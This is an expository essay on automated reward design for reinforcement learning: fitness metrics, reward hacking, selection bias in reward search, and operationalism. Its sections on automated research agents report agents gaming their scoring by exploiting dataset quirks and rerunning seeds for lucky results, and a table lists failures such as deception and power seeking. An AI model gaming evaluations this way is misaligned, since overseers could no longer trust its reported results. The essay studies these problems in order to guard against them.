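# Where the ground truth goes when reward design is automated

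## Reward functions, task metrics and automated design

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number calculated from what the agent does, using a rule called the reward function. For most of the field's history, people wrote these rules by hand. In automated reward design, another program, nowadays usually a large language model, writes many reward functions and keeps the ones that work best. Judging which work best requires a ground truth, which is whatever a procedure treats as the correct answer when it scores something else. Human designers need one too. The question is where the ground truth comes from, and whether it has much to do with what somebody wanted the agent to do.

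### A robot that has to run

Consider a simulated humanoid robot. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used one to test a language model that writes reward code. The agent receives 108 numbers describing the robot's situation and sends back 21 numbers that drive its body, and the instruction is "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible". The rule that takes the agent from situations to actions is its policy. At first the policy is more or less random and the robot falls over. After every step the reward function returns a number, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The target is the total over the whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

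$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is typically a little below 1.

The obvious reward is a score for the task itself. If the task is to cross a line 100 metres away without falling, the agent gets 1 for crossing it and 0 for anything else. This sparse task metric is hard to learn from because a robot that can't yet walk never reaches the line. Every early attempt scores 0, so the algorithm has no basis for preferring one attempt to another. Engineers therefore replace the metric with a dense reward, which gives useful feedback at every step. For a humanoid, the reward usually compares the torso's height, speed and heading with target values, so a robot that stays upright for half a second longer gets a higher reward.

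A dense reward can make training much faster. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, recalls that OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota trained about ten times more slowly on a reward based only on winning and losing than on a dense reward put together by Dota experts.

A dense reward is only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, and an agent can increase it in ways nobody intended. This is called reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 cases of it and related failures in *Specification gaming*. In one, designers wanted a boat to finish a race and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went in circles hitting the same blocks. In another, a simulated robot meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Extra reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged if it equals the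 change in some fixed "potential" as the agent moves from state to state, so that going in circles gains the agent nothing. Hand-tuned reward terms come with no such guarantee.

### The reward design problem

So there are two things to keep apart, the reward that the agent trains on and the standard by which people judge the result. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this separation into a formal problem, and most work on automated design still uses some version of it. The notation varies a little from paper to paper. *MLREF* (2026) and *RF-Agent* (2026) both give clean recent statements. The problem has four parts:

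- a world model $M = (S, A, T)$, meaning the possible states, the possible actions, and the rule for how actions change states;
- a space $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions;
- a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}_M$, which takes a reward function $R$ and returns the policy that training on $R$ produces;
- a fitness function $F$, which gives a score to any trained policy.

The goal is to find

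$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F(\mathcal{A}_M(R)).$$

The search trains a policy on each candidate reward $R$, scores that policy with the fitness function $F$, and selects the reward whose policy scores highest. $R$ does not have to resemble $F$. Singh and colleagues showed how much the two can differ in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. Fitness goes up by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking itself adds nothing. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. A reward that copied the fitness function did very poorly, and all of the rewards that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, which is not part of $F$.

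$F$ is an input to this problem, and solving it yields a reward function without changing $F$. The pseudocode for Eureka lists $F$ among the things a user must supply before the search starts, along with the task description and the environment's code. According to *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), a human operator may provide the metric or it may be "determined automatically", but the second option still leaves open where the standard for choosing the metric comes from. Singh and colleagues put almost no constraint on $F$, which can be any function from an agent's history to a number.

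In their setting that was harmless. They were thinking about evolution, where $F$ represents reproductive success and there is no intention for it to fail to capture. Someone training a robot does have an intention, and $F$ can fail to capture it. For the humanoid, Ma and colleagues set $F$ to the distance gained at each step. A robot that covers ground quickly with a gait no one would want scores well on this metric, and a perfect solution to the reward design problem would produce more of that behavior. This is a failure unless "running" is given an operational definition, one based on the procedure that measures it, and simply means distance gained.

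### How people do it by hand

The best evidence on manual reward design comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function within the past year. Of these, 22 (92%) had refined it by trial and error. Automated reward design is meant to replace this practice, and Ma and colleagues cite the survey to motivate it. They also report from the survey that 89% of respondents call their rewards sub-optimal, and later papers such as *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) repeat that figure.

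The 89% figure does not match the questionnaire that Booth and colleagues published. They asked whether people had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and respondents could tick several answers. Four of the 24 respondents said no, so at most 83% said yes. The 89% probably comes from counting ticks instead of people, since 31 of the 35 ticks went to some version of "yes". The broad point still holds, and seven people said they had caught the agent exploiting a loophole in the reward.

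While adjusting a reward, 18 of them judged it by watching the trained agent, 15 by plotting some performance metric, and 6 by plotting the return from the reward function they were changing.

Booth and colleagues then asked whether this tinkering fits a reward function too closely to one training set-up. They call a reward function overfit if another one does worse than it in the set-up where the designer tested it, but better across a wider range of algorithms and settings. They again used the food-and-water world, with time spent not hungry as the true metric. A reward function in this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true metric. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. The rank correlations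 between set-ups, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, were between 0.04 and 0.12.

Some of that is likely noise, because ten training runs per reward is not many and noise pulls a rank correlation towards zero. Noise is a less likely explanation for the extreme cases. One reward function did badly with a discount factor of 0.99 but several times better with 0.8, and the difference held up over 1,000 further runs. Another did very well with one standard learning algorithm (DDQN) and essentially failed with another (A2C). A reward function may therefore work only with the algorithm its designer used.

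In the observation study, thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same small environment. They tried about four reward functions each. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the task metric alone, but 97% of participants added extra terms. Of the 22 participants whose rewards could be tested for overfitting, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that would have done much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. That is a generous test of overfitting, and averaging over the three algorithms gives 46%.

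Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward that did not encode the task, because in at least one grid layout the best policy under their reward was not the best policy for the task. The main cause seems to be that they forgot the sum in the formula for $G$. Most participants ranked the four conditions from worst to best and gave each a number to match. One gave −1 to hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to thirsty but not hungry, and 1 to neither. The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat, even though the ranking looks sensible. The agent gets 0.3 for nearly every step it spends standing at the water, while a trip to the food risks a run of −1s once thirst returns.

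This was one toy domain, but the participants knew the true metric, in words and as a live graph, which is an advantage that real projects tend to lack. Half of them still could not turn it into a reward that meant the same thing. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited because it presupposes a true metric that someone has already specified. They recommend defining reward twice, once to state the real problem and once as a tuning device for the learning algorithm. That is good advice, but correctness then depends entirely on the first definition.

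### The automated loop

Automated methods run the same cycle with a model in the designer's chair. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which re-implements 14 published methods in one framework, describes a common structure. Reduced to essentials, it looks like this:

```
 description  →  candidates  →  training  →  score  →  revision
  (prompt)           ↑                     (metric or     │
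                     │                      evaluator)    │
                     └────────────────────────────────────┘
```

The model reads a description of the task, usually along with the simulator's source code, and writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. Some methods first check these for errors. Each remaining candidate is used to train a policy, the policy is scored, and the model revises the best candidates based on the results. In one round of a Eureka run, on a task where a robot arm has to press a button, the model wrote eight reward functions. All eight passed the error check, so only the score could tell them apart. The best produced a policy that pressed the button 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never did.

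A standard of correctness enters this loop in three places.

In its original role, the metric $F$ is a program that computes the score from the state of the simulator, for instance from whether the button is down. Eureka and other methods that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* classes as supervised use $F$ this way.

**The evaluator** is a person or model that looks at the behaviour and gives a verdict, which serves as the score. A model in this role is called a judge. In one method, RDA, a vision-language model judges from still frames of a run how far the robot got with the task, and the benchmark's metric is never used.

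**The prompt.** Automated reward design needs a text description of the task. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) adds this text to the formal problem as a fifth element, a string $q$, and assumes that the search has no access to $F$. The standard for success then has to come from the wording of $q$ and the evaluator together.

The reward function and the task metric can overlap. In ROOT, a language model expands the user's request into a longer specification, and both the model that writes the rewards and the model that judges the videos work from it. Sadikoglu and colleagues use models from two different companies, which should help with some mistakes, but it would not help if the expansion had misread what the user meant by a trot.

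Sadikoglu and colleagues also state their ideal objective, which is to minimise the expected discrepancy $d_H(\tau, T)$ between a run $\tau$ and the behaviour the user intended by task $T$. Their example of a large discrepancy is a four-legged robot that should trot but earns a high reward for forward motion by pulling itself along on its front legs and dragging the hind ones. The $H$ stands for human, as the criterion is implicit in a person's head, and the search never evaluates it directly.

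### Two tests for a check

If what matters can't be measured during the search, the result depends on the checks used in its place. A check is *independent grounding* for a stage of the loop if it passes two tests.

1. **Relevance to the intention.** The check responds to what the designer intended. Among policies that the stage scores alike, it can tell the intended behaviour from the unintended.
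2. **Independence of error.** Its mistakes do not come from the stage it is checking. When the stage is wrong about a policy, the check is no more likely than usual to be wrong about it too.

Either test is easy to pass alone. A coin toss is independent of every error in the loop but has no relevance, while running the same judge a second time is exactly as relevant as running it once but adds no independence. Independence and relevance are also matters of degree. The six survey respondents who plotted the return from their own changing reward were using a measure with almost no independence, and Booth and colleagues note that researchers often also use the reward function to measure success.

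The human ratings in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* show that a metric can be independent of the rewards it checks but not very relevant to what the designer wanted. The model that writes the candidate rewards is not given the benchmark's own reward for making a humanoid walk or crawl, so the candidates don't copy its flaws. Of 67 learned policies, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both scored about as well. The benchmark's reward is therefore not very relevant if the robot was meant to move as a person would.

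Human ratings of videos agreed less with the benchmark score on tasks where a robot assists a patient than on simple arm tasks. Two of the researchers rated recorded runs for whether the robot had completed the task, and their ratings correlated with the score at 0.36 on the patient tasks and 0.78 on the arm tasks. Two raters is a very small study, and the benchmark score is itself fallible, but a plausible explanation is that success with patients depends on things like contact force, which a video does not show. The researchers expect model judges to struggle with the same cases. If they are right, a person who checks a model judge by watching the same video will miss the same failures. In one of the patient runs, the robot had to scratch an itch and scored well on the benchmark's reward, even though a force reading would have shown that it pressed on the arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons,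 enough to cause severe pain.

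## The fitness metric that selects generated rewards

Singh and colleagues turned to evolution to explain why animals play and explore when they gain nothing from it at the time. The proposed explanation is that an animal that enjoys play becomes better at feeding itself later, so evolution can favour that enjoyment. A reward can therefore improve fitness without measuring it. Automated reward design depends on the same possibility, because searching for a reward is only useful if training on it can work better than training on the task metric itself.

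### An animal that likes opening boxes

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) defined the optimal reward as the one with the highest expected fitness over a range of environments. Its $F$ covers the agent's whole lifetime, so a reward that makes the agent learn sooner scores higher, whereas most later systems score only the final policy. The candidates include the reward that copies fitness, so the optimal reward can't do worse than the copy, and in the food-and-water world it did better.

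Another experiment uses a six-by-six grid with boxes in two corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half open for one step and then the food escapes, so the agent has to eat immediately. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds one to fitness. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning values to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes. In the harder version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000, so it can't gain any fitness in the first half of its life.

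The best reward for this version gave 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, −0.01 for being hungry with a box half open, and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. Because the penalty was smaller when a box was half open, the agent learned to open boxes even while they were empty. It therefore already knew how to open them when food appeared at step 10,000, and its fitness rose at a nearly constant rate from then on. With the best reward that distinguished only between eating and not eating, the agent had to start learning about boxes at that point. It also tended to wait beside one box for it to close, although running back and forth between the two would have produced more meals.

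This difference comes from the limits of the learner. The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action leads to and corrects those estimates with experience. With unlimited experience, the agent would find the best policy for any reward, and a reward that copied fitness would be hard to improve on. One lifetime is too short for that. A meal takes several correct moves in a row, so a reward for meals alone is sparse. Rewarding a half-open box as well makes rewards more frequent.

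Even the small penalty for hunger matters. The estimates start near zero, so a penalty of 0.01 for each hungry step makes actions the agent has tried look slightly worse than actions it hasn't, and it keeps exploring. Rewards that gave exactly zero for hunger did much worse, probably because they lack this effect.

A good reward is therefore good for a particular learner, which fits Booth and colleagues' finding that rewards often fail when the algorithm changes. It is also easy to overshoot. Some rewards kept both boxes open more of the time than the best one did, but the agents had fewer meals because they didn't stop to eat. In the food-and-water world, fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value beat the rewards that ignored thirst. Nobody could tell this from the reward functions alone. Singh and colleagues found it by running the candidates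 and counting meals, which were all that mattered in their made-up world.

### Four hundred reward functions per task

In Eureka, Ma and colleagues replaced the table of reward values with program code and the exhaustive search with a language model, GPT-4. Eureka follows the loop of writing, training, scoring and revising described earlier, with 16 reward functions per round. Some crashed, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. The candidate with the highest $F$ goes back into the prompt with a text summary of its training, and the model writes 16 modified versions. After five rounds, the run returns the highest-scoring reward. Each task gets five separate runs, for a total of 400 candidates.

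Ma and colleagues include the text summary, which they call reward reflection, because $F$ alone can show that a reward failed but not why. Each generated reward function must report its components separately, such as a term for distance and a term for rotation. The summary lists the value of each component at intervals during training, next to the value of $F$. The prompt advises the model to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, to rescale, rewrite or remove a component that barely changes, and to scale down one that is much larger than the others. When Ma and colleagues cut the summary back to $F$ alone, the average normalised score on one of their two benchmarks fell by 28.6%. Iteration also helped, as two rounds of 16 attempts did better than a single round of 32.

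The main results cover 29 simulated environments with ten kinds of robot. Eureka "outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks", with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to be 24 of the 29 tasks, made up of all nine in the Isaac benchmark and 15 of the 20 in the Dexterity benchmark. Elsewhere Ma and colleagues say Eureka performs better than or on par with the human rewards on those 24, so the figure probably includes some ties.

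Normalising is necessary because the metric differs between tasks. On the Isaac tasks the formula is

$$\frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|},$$

where each term is a score on $F$. "Sparse" is the score after training directly on the metric, and "Human" is the score after training on the reward that came with the benchmark. A method that does no better than training on the metric gets 0, and one that matches the human reward gets 1.

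So $F$ is used twice, first to choose the winning reward and then to compare it with the human one. "Better than human" means better by $F$, after a search that optimised $F$. In some respects the comparison favours the human rewards. Each final reward gets five fresh training runs, and the algorithm uses the benchmark's settings, which were tuned to make the human rewards work. But nobody wrote 400 variants of each human reward and kept the one with the highest $F$. Eureka's first-round rewards scored below the human ones and overtook them only over the later rounds of selection and revision.

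This $F$ came with the benchmarks and is usually one line of code. For balancing a pole on a cart, $F$ is how long the pole stays up. For opening a cabinet, it is 1 if the door has moved past a set position. In one task, two robot hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, and $F$ is 1 when the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out.

When the metric and the task description disagree, the search selects rewards by the metric. The language model received, word for word, a description of the DoorCloseInward task that asks for a closed door to be opened, but the metric gives credit when the door handle distance is below 0.5. For DoorOpenInward, the description asks for an open door to be closed, and the metric gives credit when the distance is above 0.5. If this is the distance between the handles of a double door, as the name suggests, both descriptions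 are backwards. A reward function that followed the text would then score zero, and the search would discard it. That is fortunate here because the metrics match the task names, but the search would also discard a correct reward function if the text were right and the metric wrong.

### Better searches for the same metric

Eureka's search is greedy. Each round builds on the best reward from the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Much of the later work tries to fix this. *RF-Agent* arranges all the candidates in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs, to decide which branch to extend. The language model can then change a reward's structure or weights, take parts from high-scoring candidates elsewhere in the tree, reason over a branch's history, or write a deliberately different reward. *MLREF* stores individual reward components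 in a pool and reuses the ones that work. It evaluates a component partly by how closely its values follow the fitness metric $F$ during training, so $F$ is used to evaluate components as well as complete rewards.

*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three roles. In the first, the model looks for unusual ideas; in the second, it makes cautious repairs to the current best reward; and in the third, it combines good rewards. Early rounds favour the first role, and later rounds favour the other two.

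These changes raise scores. On a scale where the human reward gets 1, Chang and colleagues report an average over six Isaac tasks of 2.49 for their own system, 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka, with the same language model and number of candidates for each. All three newer systems take their metrics from the benchmarks Eureka used and report their final comparisons on those same metrics. Early candidates on hard tasks often score near zero, so $F$ can't show which are promising. RF-Agent's search therefore also uses the language model's own forecast of how likely a reward is to produce an expert-level policy. The forecast counts for less as the search goes on, and the reported results don't include it.

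Outside these benchmarks, researchers have to assemble a metric themselves. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) designs rewards for a robot that crosses a crowd, where training a full policy for every candidate would take too much computation. The search first ranks recorded trajectories by a fixed rule (success above progress above collision) and checks, without any training, whether each candidate reward would rank them in the same order. Candidates that pass then go through 16 rounds of brief training with a small policy and three rounds of full training. In these later stages, the language model uses success rate, collision rate, travel time and several other measures to revise the rewards and rank the finalists. The researchers chose these measures but left the model to trade them off.

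With pedestrians who vary in speed and sometimes change their goals, the robot reached its destination 93.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% under the human-designed reward of an earlier system, CrowdNav++. Collisions fell from 7.9% to 4.5%. But the intrusion ratio, which measures how much of the time the robot is in space where people are about to walk, rose from 4.18 to 7.71. With more predictable pedestrians, it rose from 3.06 to 8.89. Zhao and colleagues list intrusion as a secondary measure, and they illustrate their method with a scene in which the older robot barges through a group and the new one goes around it. Averaged over all the test episodes, however, the new robot intrudes more. Whether it is better depends on how much its designers mind it cutting people off, and the search included no independent measure of that.

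In *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks*, Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo (2026) search for a reward for training 140 simulated satellites to pass data along. Their metric is goodput, the amount of data that arrives per second. The search stops as soon as a candidate beats the goodput of an expert-written reward in a training window of 0.2 seconds of simulated time. This happened by the third round with each of two language models.

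They then tested the selected rewards for longer, which few papers in this area do. The policies trained for a full second, then ran for 12 seconds without further learning. Those trained on the expert reward averaged 1,452 megabits per second, and those trained on the two generated rewards averaged 1,410 and 1,324. Each reward had ten runs, with standard deviations between 130 and 240, so neither gap is clearly more than noise. But the generated rewards no longer showed the lead that had ended the search. Casas and colleagues describe them as competitive with the expert's, which is fair for the better of the two. A lead over 0.2 seconds may have little to do with performance over 12. Or the winning candidates may have been partly lucky, as one should expect when a search stops at the first score above a threshold.

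### How much of a winning score is error

Choosing the highest score favours candidates whose scores are too high. Suppose that each candidate's score is $F = U + E$, where $U$ is how good its policy really is for the designer's purpose and $E$ is error. Let $U$ and $E$ be independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then $F$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is $1.77 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.50$. The winner's expected value to the designer is

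$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{win}}] = \frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma_U^2 + \sigma_E^2}\;\mathbb{E}[F_{\text{win}}],$$

where $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_E$ are the two standard deviations. Half the variance of $F$ comes from error, so half of the winning score does as well, and $U$ is only 1.25.

If the error has standard deviation 2 instead, the winner's expected score rises to 3.95, but the policy is worse, with its expected $U$ falling to 0.79. A perfect metric would give an expected $U$ of 1.77. Selection still helps, since a random candidate would have an expected $U$ of 0, but it helps much less than the score suggests.

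The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent draws from one distribution, but in Eureka, later candidates are edits of earlier winners. It also assumes that error is unrelated to value. That is doubtful when a language model revises candidates based on their scores, because the scores don't distinguish an edit that increases $E$ from one that increases $U$.

The source of the error $E$ also matters. If $E$ is luck in training, retraining the winner replaces it with new luck that averages zero, and the expected score drops from 2.50 to 1.25. If $E$ is a flaw in the metric, such as counting distance regardless of gait quality, retraining reproduces it and the expected score stays at 2.50. Ma and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both retrain with their final rewards from several random starting points, which corrects for luck but not for flaws in the metric.

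A bell curve is a mild assumption about the errors, because it makes very large ones extremely rare. In reward hacking, most policies score roughly what their performance merits, but occasionally one finds a loophole that scores far higher than doing the task as intended. To model this, we keep the first set-up but give one candidate in 200 a loophole that adds 10 to its error. The table compares 16 candidates, the number in one round of Eureka, with 400, the number in a full search.

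| Error in the metric | Candidates | Winner's expected $F$ | Winner's expected $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Standard deviation 2 | 16 | 3.95 | 0.79 |
| Standard deviation 1 | 400 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Standard deviation 1, rare loophole | 16 | 3.1 | 1.15 |
| Standard deviation 1, rare loophole | 400 | 9.9 | 0.61 |

A longer search finds better policies when errors follow a bell curve, but with the loophole it triples the winning score and roughly halves the winner's value to the designer. A loophole is unlikely among 16 candidates and likely among 400. When exactly one candidate has it, that candidate almost always wins, and its $U$ is no better than a randomly picked candidate's. If $E$ has no upper limit and its extreme values are common enough (as in a power law) while $U$ follows a bell curve, the winner's expected $U$ falls back to 0 as the number of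 candidates grows.

This makes rising scores hard to interpret. When Chang and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 20 to 120, the score of a simulated four-legged robot told to run forward rose from 6.08 to 7.98, and the success rate at taking the cap off a pen rose from 60% to 95%. They present this as a stronger search, which it is when measured by $F$. But $F$ rises with the number of candidates in every case in the table, including the one where $U$ falls. A pass-or-fail metric such as the pen's at least limits how large an error can be. Once every run passes, though, as happened with the cabinet task in the same paper, the metric can't distinguish a robot that eases the door open from one that wrenches it.

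### Searching over training methods

The same kind of search now runs over whole training methods for language models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap a method closed, where 0 means no better than the weak model and 1 means as good as the strong model trained on correct labels. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning published methods.

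The agents could submit results for scoring as often as they liked, and some of their high scores came from exploiting the scoring. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they could score well without using the weak model's labels. On programming problems, they grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. They also tried different random seeds and kept the lucky ones. The researchers therefore ran the main search on a third dataset, of chat preferences, that was harder to exploit, then tried two of the resulting methods on the mathematics and programming problems. One worked on both, and the other failed on programming. A further test of one of the top methods, at the scale of a commercial model, gave an improvement too small to distinguish from noise.

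In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made the metric much harder to exploit. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour with existing public tests, and had agents look for training methods that reduce each one in a small open model.

| Failure | What counts against the model | Model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer because the user believes otherwise | Qwen3.5-2B |
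| Jailbreaks | Carrying out a harmful request disguised by an adversarial prompt | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in data or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what it privately knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Claims that the given source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
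| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape the answer | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each failure, the agents tried to improve between three and five benchmarks at once. Each benchmark scores answers in one of three ways. Some use a rule, such as matching the text of the answer or comparing the probabilities that the model gives to different answers. Others have a language model grade free-form answers, or run a conversation of several turns and grade the transcript. On each benchmark $b$, the result is the share of the possible improvement that the new training achieves:

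$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents' overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 60% with an ordinary average but scores 0 here. Exploiting a flaw in a single benchmark therefore doesn't help an agent unless its method also does well on the others. A method is also disqualified if the trained model is clearly worse than the original on any of three tests of general ability.

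Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, with about half an hour of training per method. They knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and a separate model checked their code for leaks. The researchers still caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those. In some of these runs, agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which selects only on $E$.

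The agents raised the score on all ten failures. Anthropic, the AI company where much of the work took place, gives the example of deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. But the 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues point out that taking the maximum of so many noisy scores biases the figure upwards, and they don't treat the result as a direct contest.

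For this reason, the held-out tests are better evidence than the scores. For each failure, the researchers held out one benchmark that the agents were never shown or told about. The top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark in all ten cases. From the leading methods, the researchers then picked the one that did best on the held-out benchmark and tested it with Petri, a tool that puts a model through open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Petri had played no part in any earlier selection. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation, and so did models up to 4.7 times larger trained by the same methods. When agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

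This is much stronger evidence than retraining on the same metric can give, because a held-out benchmark still measures the same failure but doesn't share every quirk of the benchmarks that the agents optimised. However, beating an untrained model shows only that some of the improvement is real, not how much of a figure like 85% is. A test also stops being held out once a search uses it. In a later experiment on two much larger models, agents optimised the Petri scores directly, so a better Petri score there is not a separate check.

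Chen and colleagues still relied on people to supply the standard. They picked failures for which good benchmarks existed, and they propose a division of labour in which a human chooses or builds the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and humans refine them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about research that lacks good benchmarks because the work is hard for anyone to judge, so nobody can hold out a second benchmark to check the results. It warns that agents may produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither the agents nor the people checking them notice.

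## Whether a metric can define the intended task

The formula $F = U + E$ separates what a policy is worth to the designer from the error in its score. Someone conducting a search could reject that separation by defining "running", in this project, as distance gained per step, so that a policy that gains more distance runs better by definition. A lucky training run would still count as an error, but the metric itself could not be flawed. The idea that a measuring procedure can define a word comes from physics, where there was a good reason for it.

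### Length by ruler and length by light

The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman studied materials under extreme pressure. The philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) that Bridgman reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent new ways of measuring them as he went. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he proposed that any concept means "nothing more than a set of operations", a view that became known as operationalism.

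His main example is length. To measure a plot of land, you lay a rod along it, mark where the rod ends, move the rod up to the mark and count how many times it fits. Over larger areas, surveyors measure one line this way and then sight distant points from both ends. They calculate the other distances from the angles between the beams of light, assuming that light travels in straight lines and obeys Euclid's geometry. Nobody could use a rod at all to measure the distance to the Moon.

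Since these are different operations, Bridgman held that they define different concepts, which strictly should have different names. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) labels them "length-1", for rulers, and "length-2", for timed pulses of light or radio. Bridgman allowed people to keep using one name as long as the results agree wherever both operations are possible. But he warned that more accurate measurements might one day show that the results disagree in less familiar conditions.

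Before Einstein, physicists treated simultaneity as a property of the two events only. Einstein asked how anyone would establish it for events in different places. He proposed sending light from each event to the midpoint between them and checking whether the beams arrive together. The result depends on how the observer is moving.

Length has the same problem. You can measure a moving streetcar by climbing aboard with a metre stick, or two observers on the ground with synchronised clocks can mark where its ends are at the same instant and measure the distance between the marks. The two procedures agree when the car is stationary, but at very high speeds the second gives a shorter length than the first. Bridgman thought that physicists who had paid attention to their own procedures would have been ready for relativity, and he wanted to spare them another shock like it.

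Bridgman would say that the word "running" also covers two tasks if it is measured in two ways, even where the two measures mostly agree. One metric for a humanoid is the distance it gains at each step, and another is the time it takes to cross a line 100 metres away without falling. For robots with a steady gait, the two metrics rank policies in much the same order. But a robot that sprints and falls over after 60 metres may do well on the first metric and fails on the second.

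### Objections to operationalism

The philosopher Donald Gillies objected in 1972 that if a measuring procedure defines its concept, the procedure is automatically valid, and nobody can sensibly ask whether it is. Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, shows how this works for intelligence tests. In classical test theory, your true score is the average you would get over many imagined repetitions of the test. If intelligence is defined as the true score on an IQ test, then the test measures intelligence perfectly. By the same reasoning, every other test perfectly measures a concept of its own.

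This view leaves room for some error, since you can have a bad day and score below your average. But the average itself can't be wrong, just as a fitness metric can't be wrong about a task it defines.

Carl Hempel, another philosopher, was more worried about the number of concepts. If every procedure defines its own concept, there is no end to the number of different lengths and temperatures, and science loses the simple, unified account of nature it aims for. He added that scientists often revise a measuring procedure as their theories improve, which is hard to make sense of if the procedure was the definition. Bridgman allowed different procedures to share a name, which helps in practice. But *Operationism again* points out that several procedures can measure one concept only if the concept is somehow separate from the procedures.

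Research on automated design relies on concepts that are separate from the benchmarks used to measure them. When Chen and colleagues had agents reduce sycophancy in a language model, they checked the result on a held-out benchmark. If each benchmark defined its own concept, the held-out benchmark would measure something other than the sycophancy the agents were working on. Success there would be a coincidence, and it couldn't confirm that the method had reduced that sycophancy. A strict operationalist therefore has to give up the best evidence that a high score reflects a real improvement.

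The physicist Henry Margenau asked what counts as an operation. If thinking and pencil-and-paper work count, almost any concept has an operational definition, so requiring one is trivial. If only laboratory procedures count, the requirement is too narrow, because even the simplest measurement also involves counting and calculation. The same choice arises in defining a robot's task. If watching a video and deciding that the gait looks right counts as an operation, then "running well" already has an operational definition, but that definition is somebody's unexplained judgment. If only code counts, no task can involve anything the simulator doesn't record.

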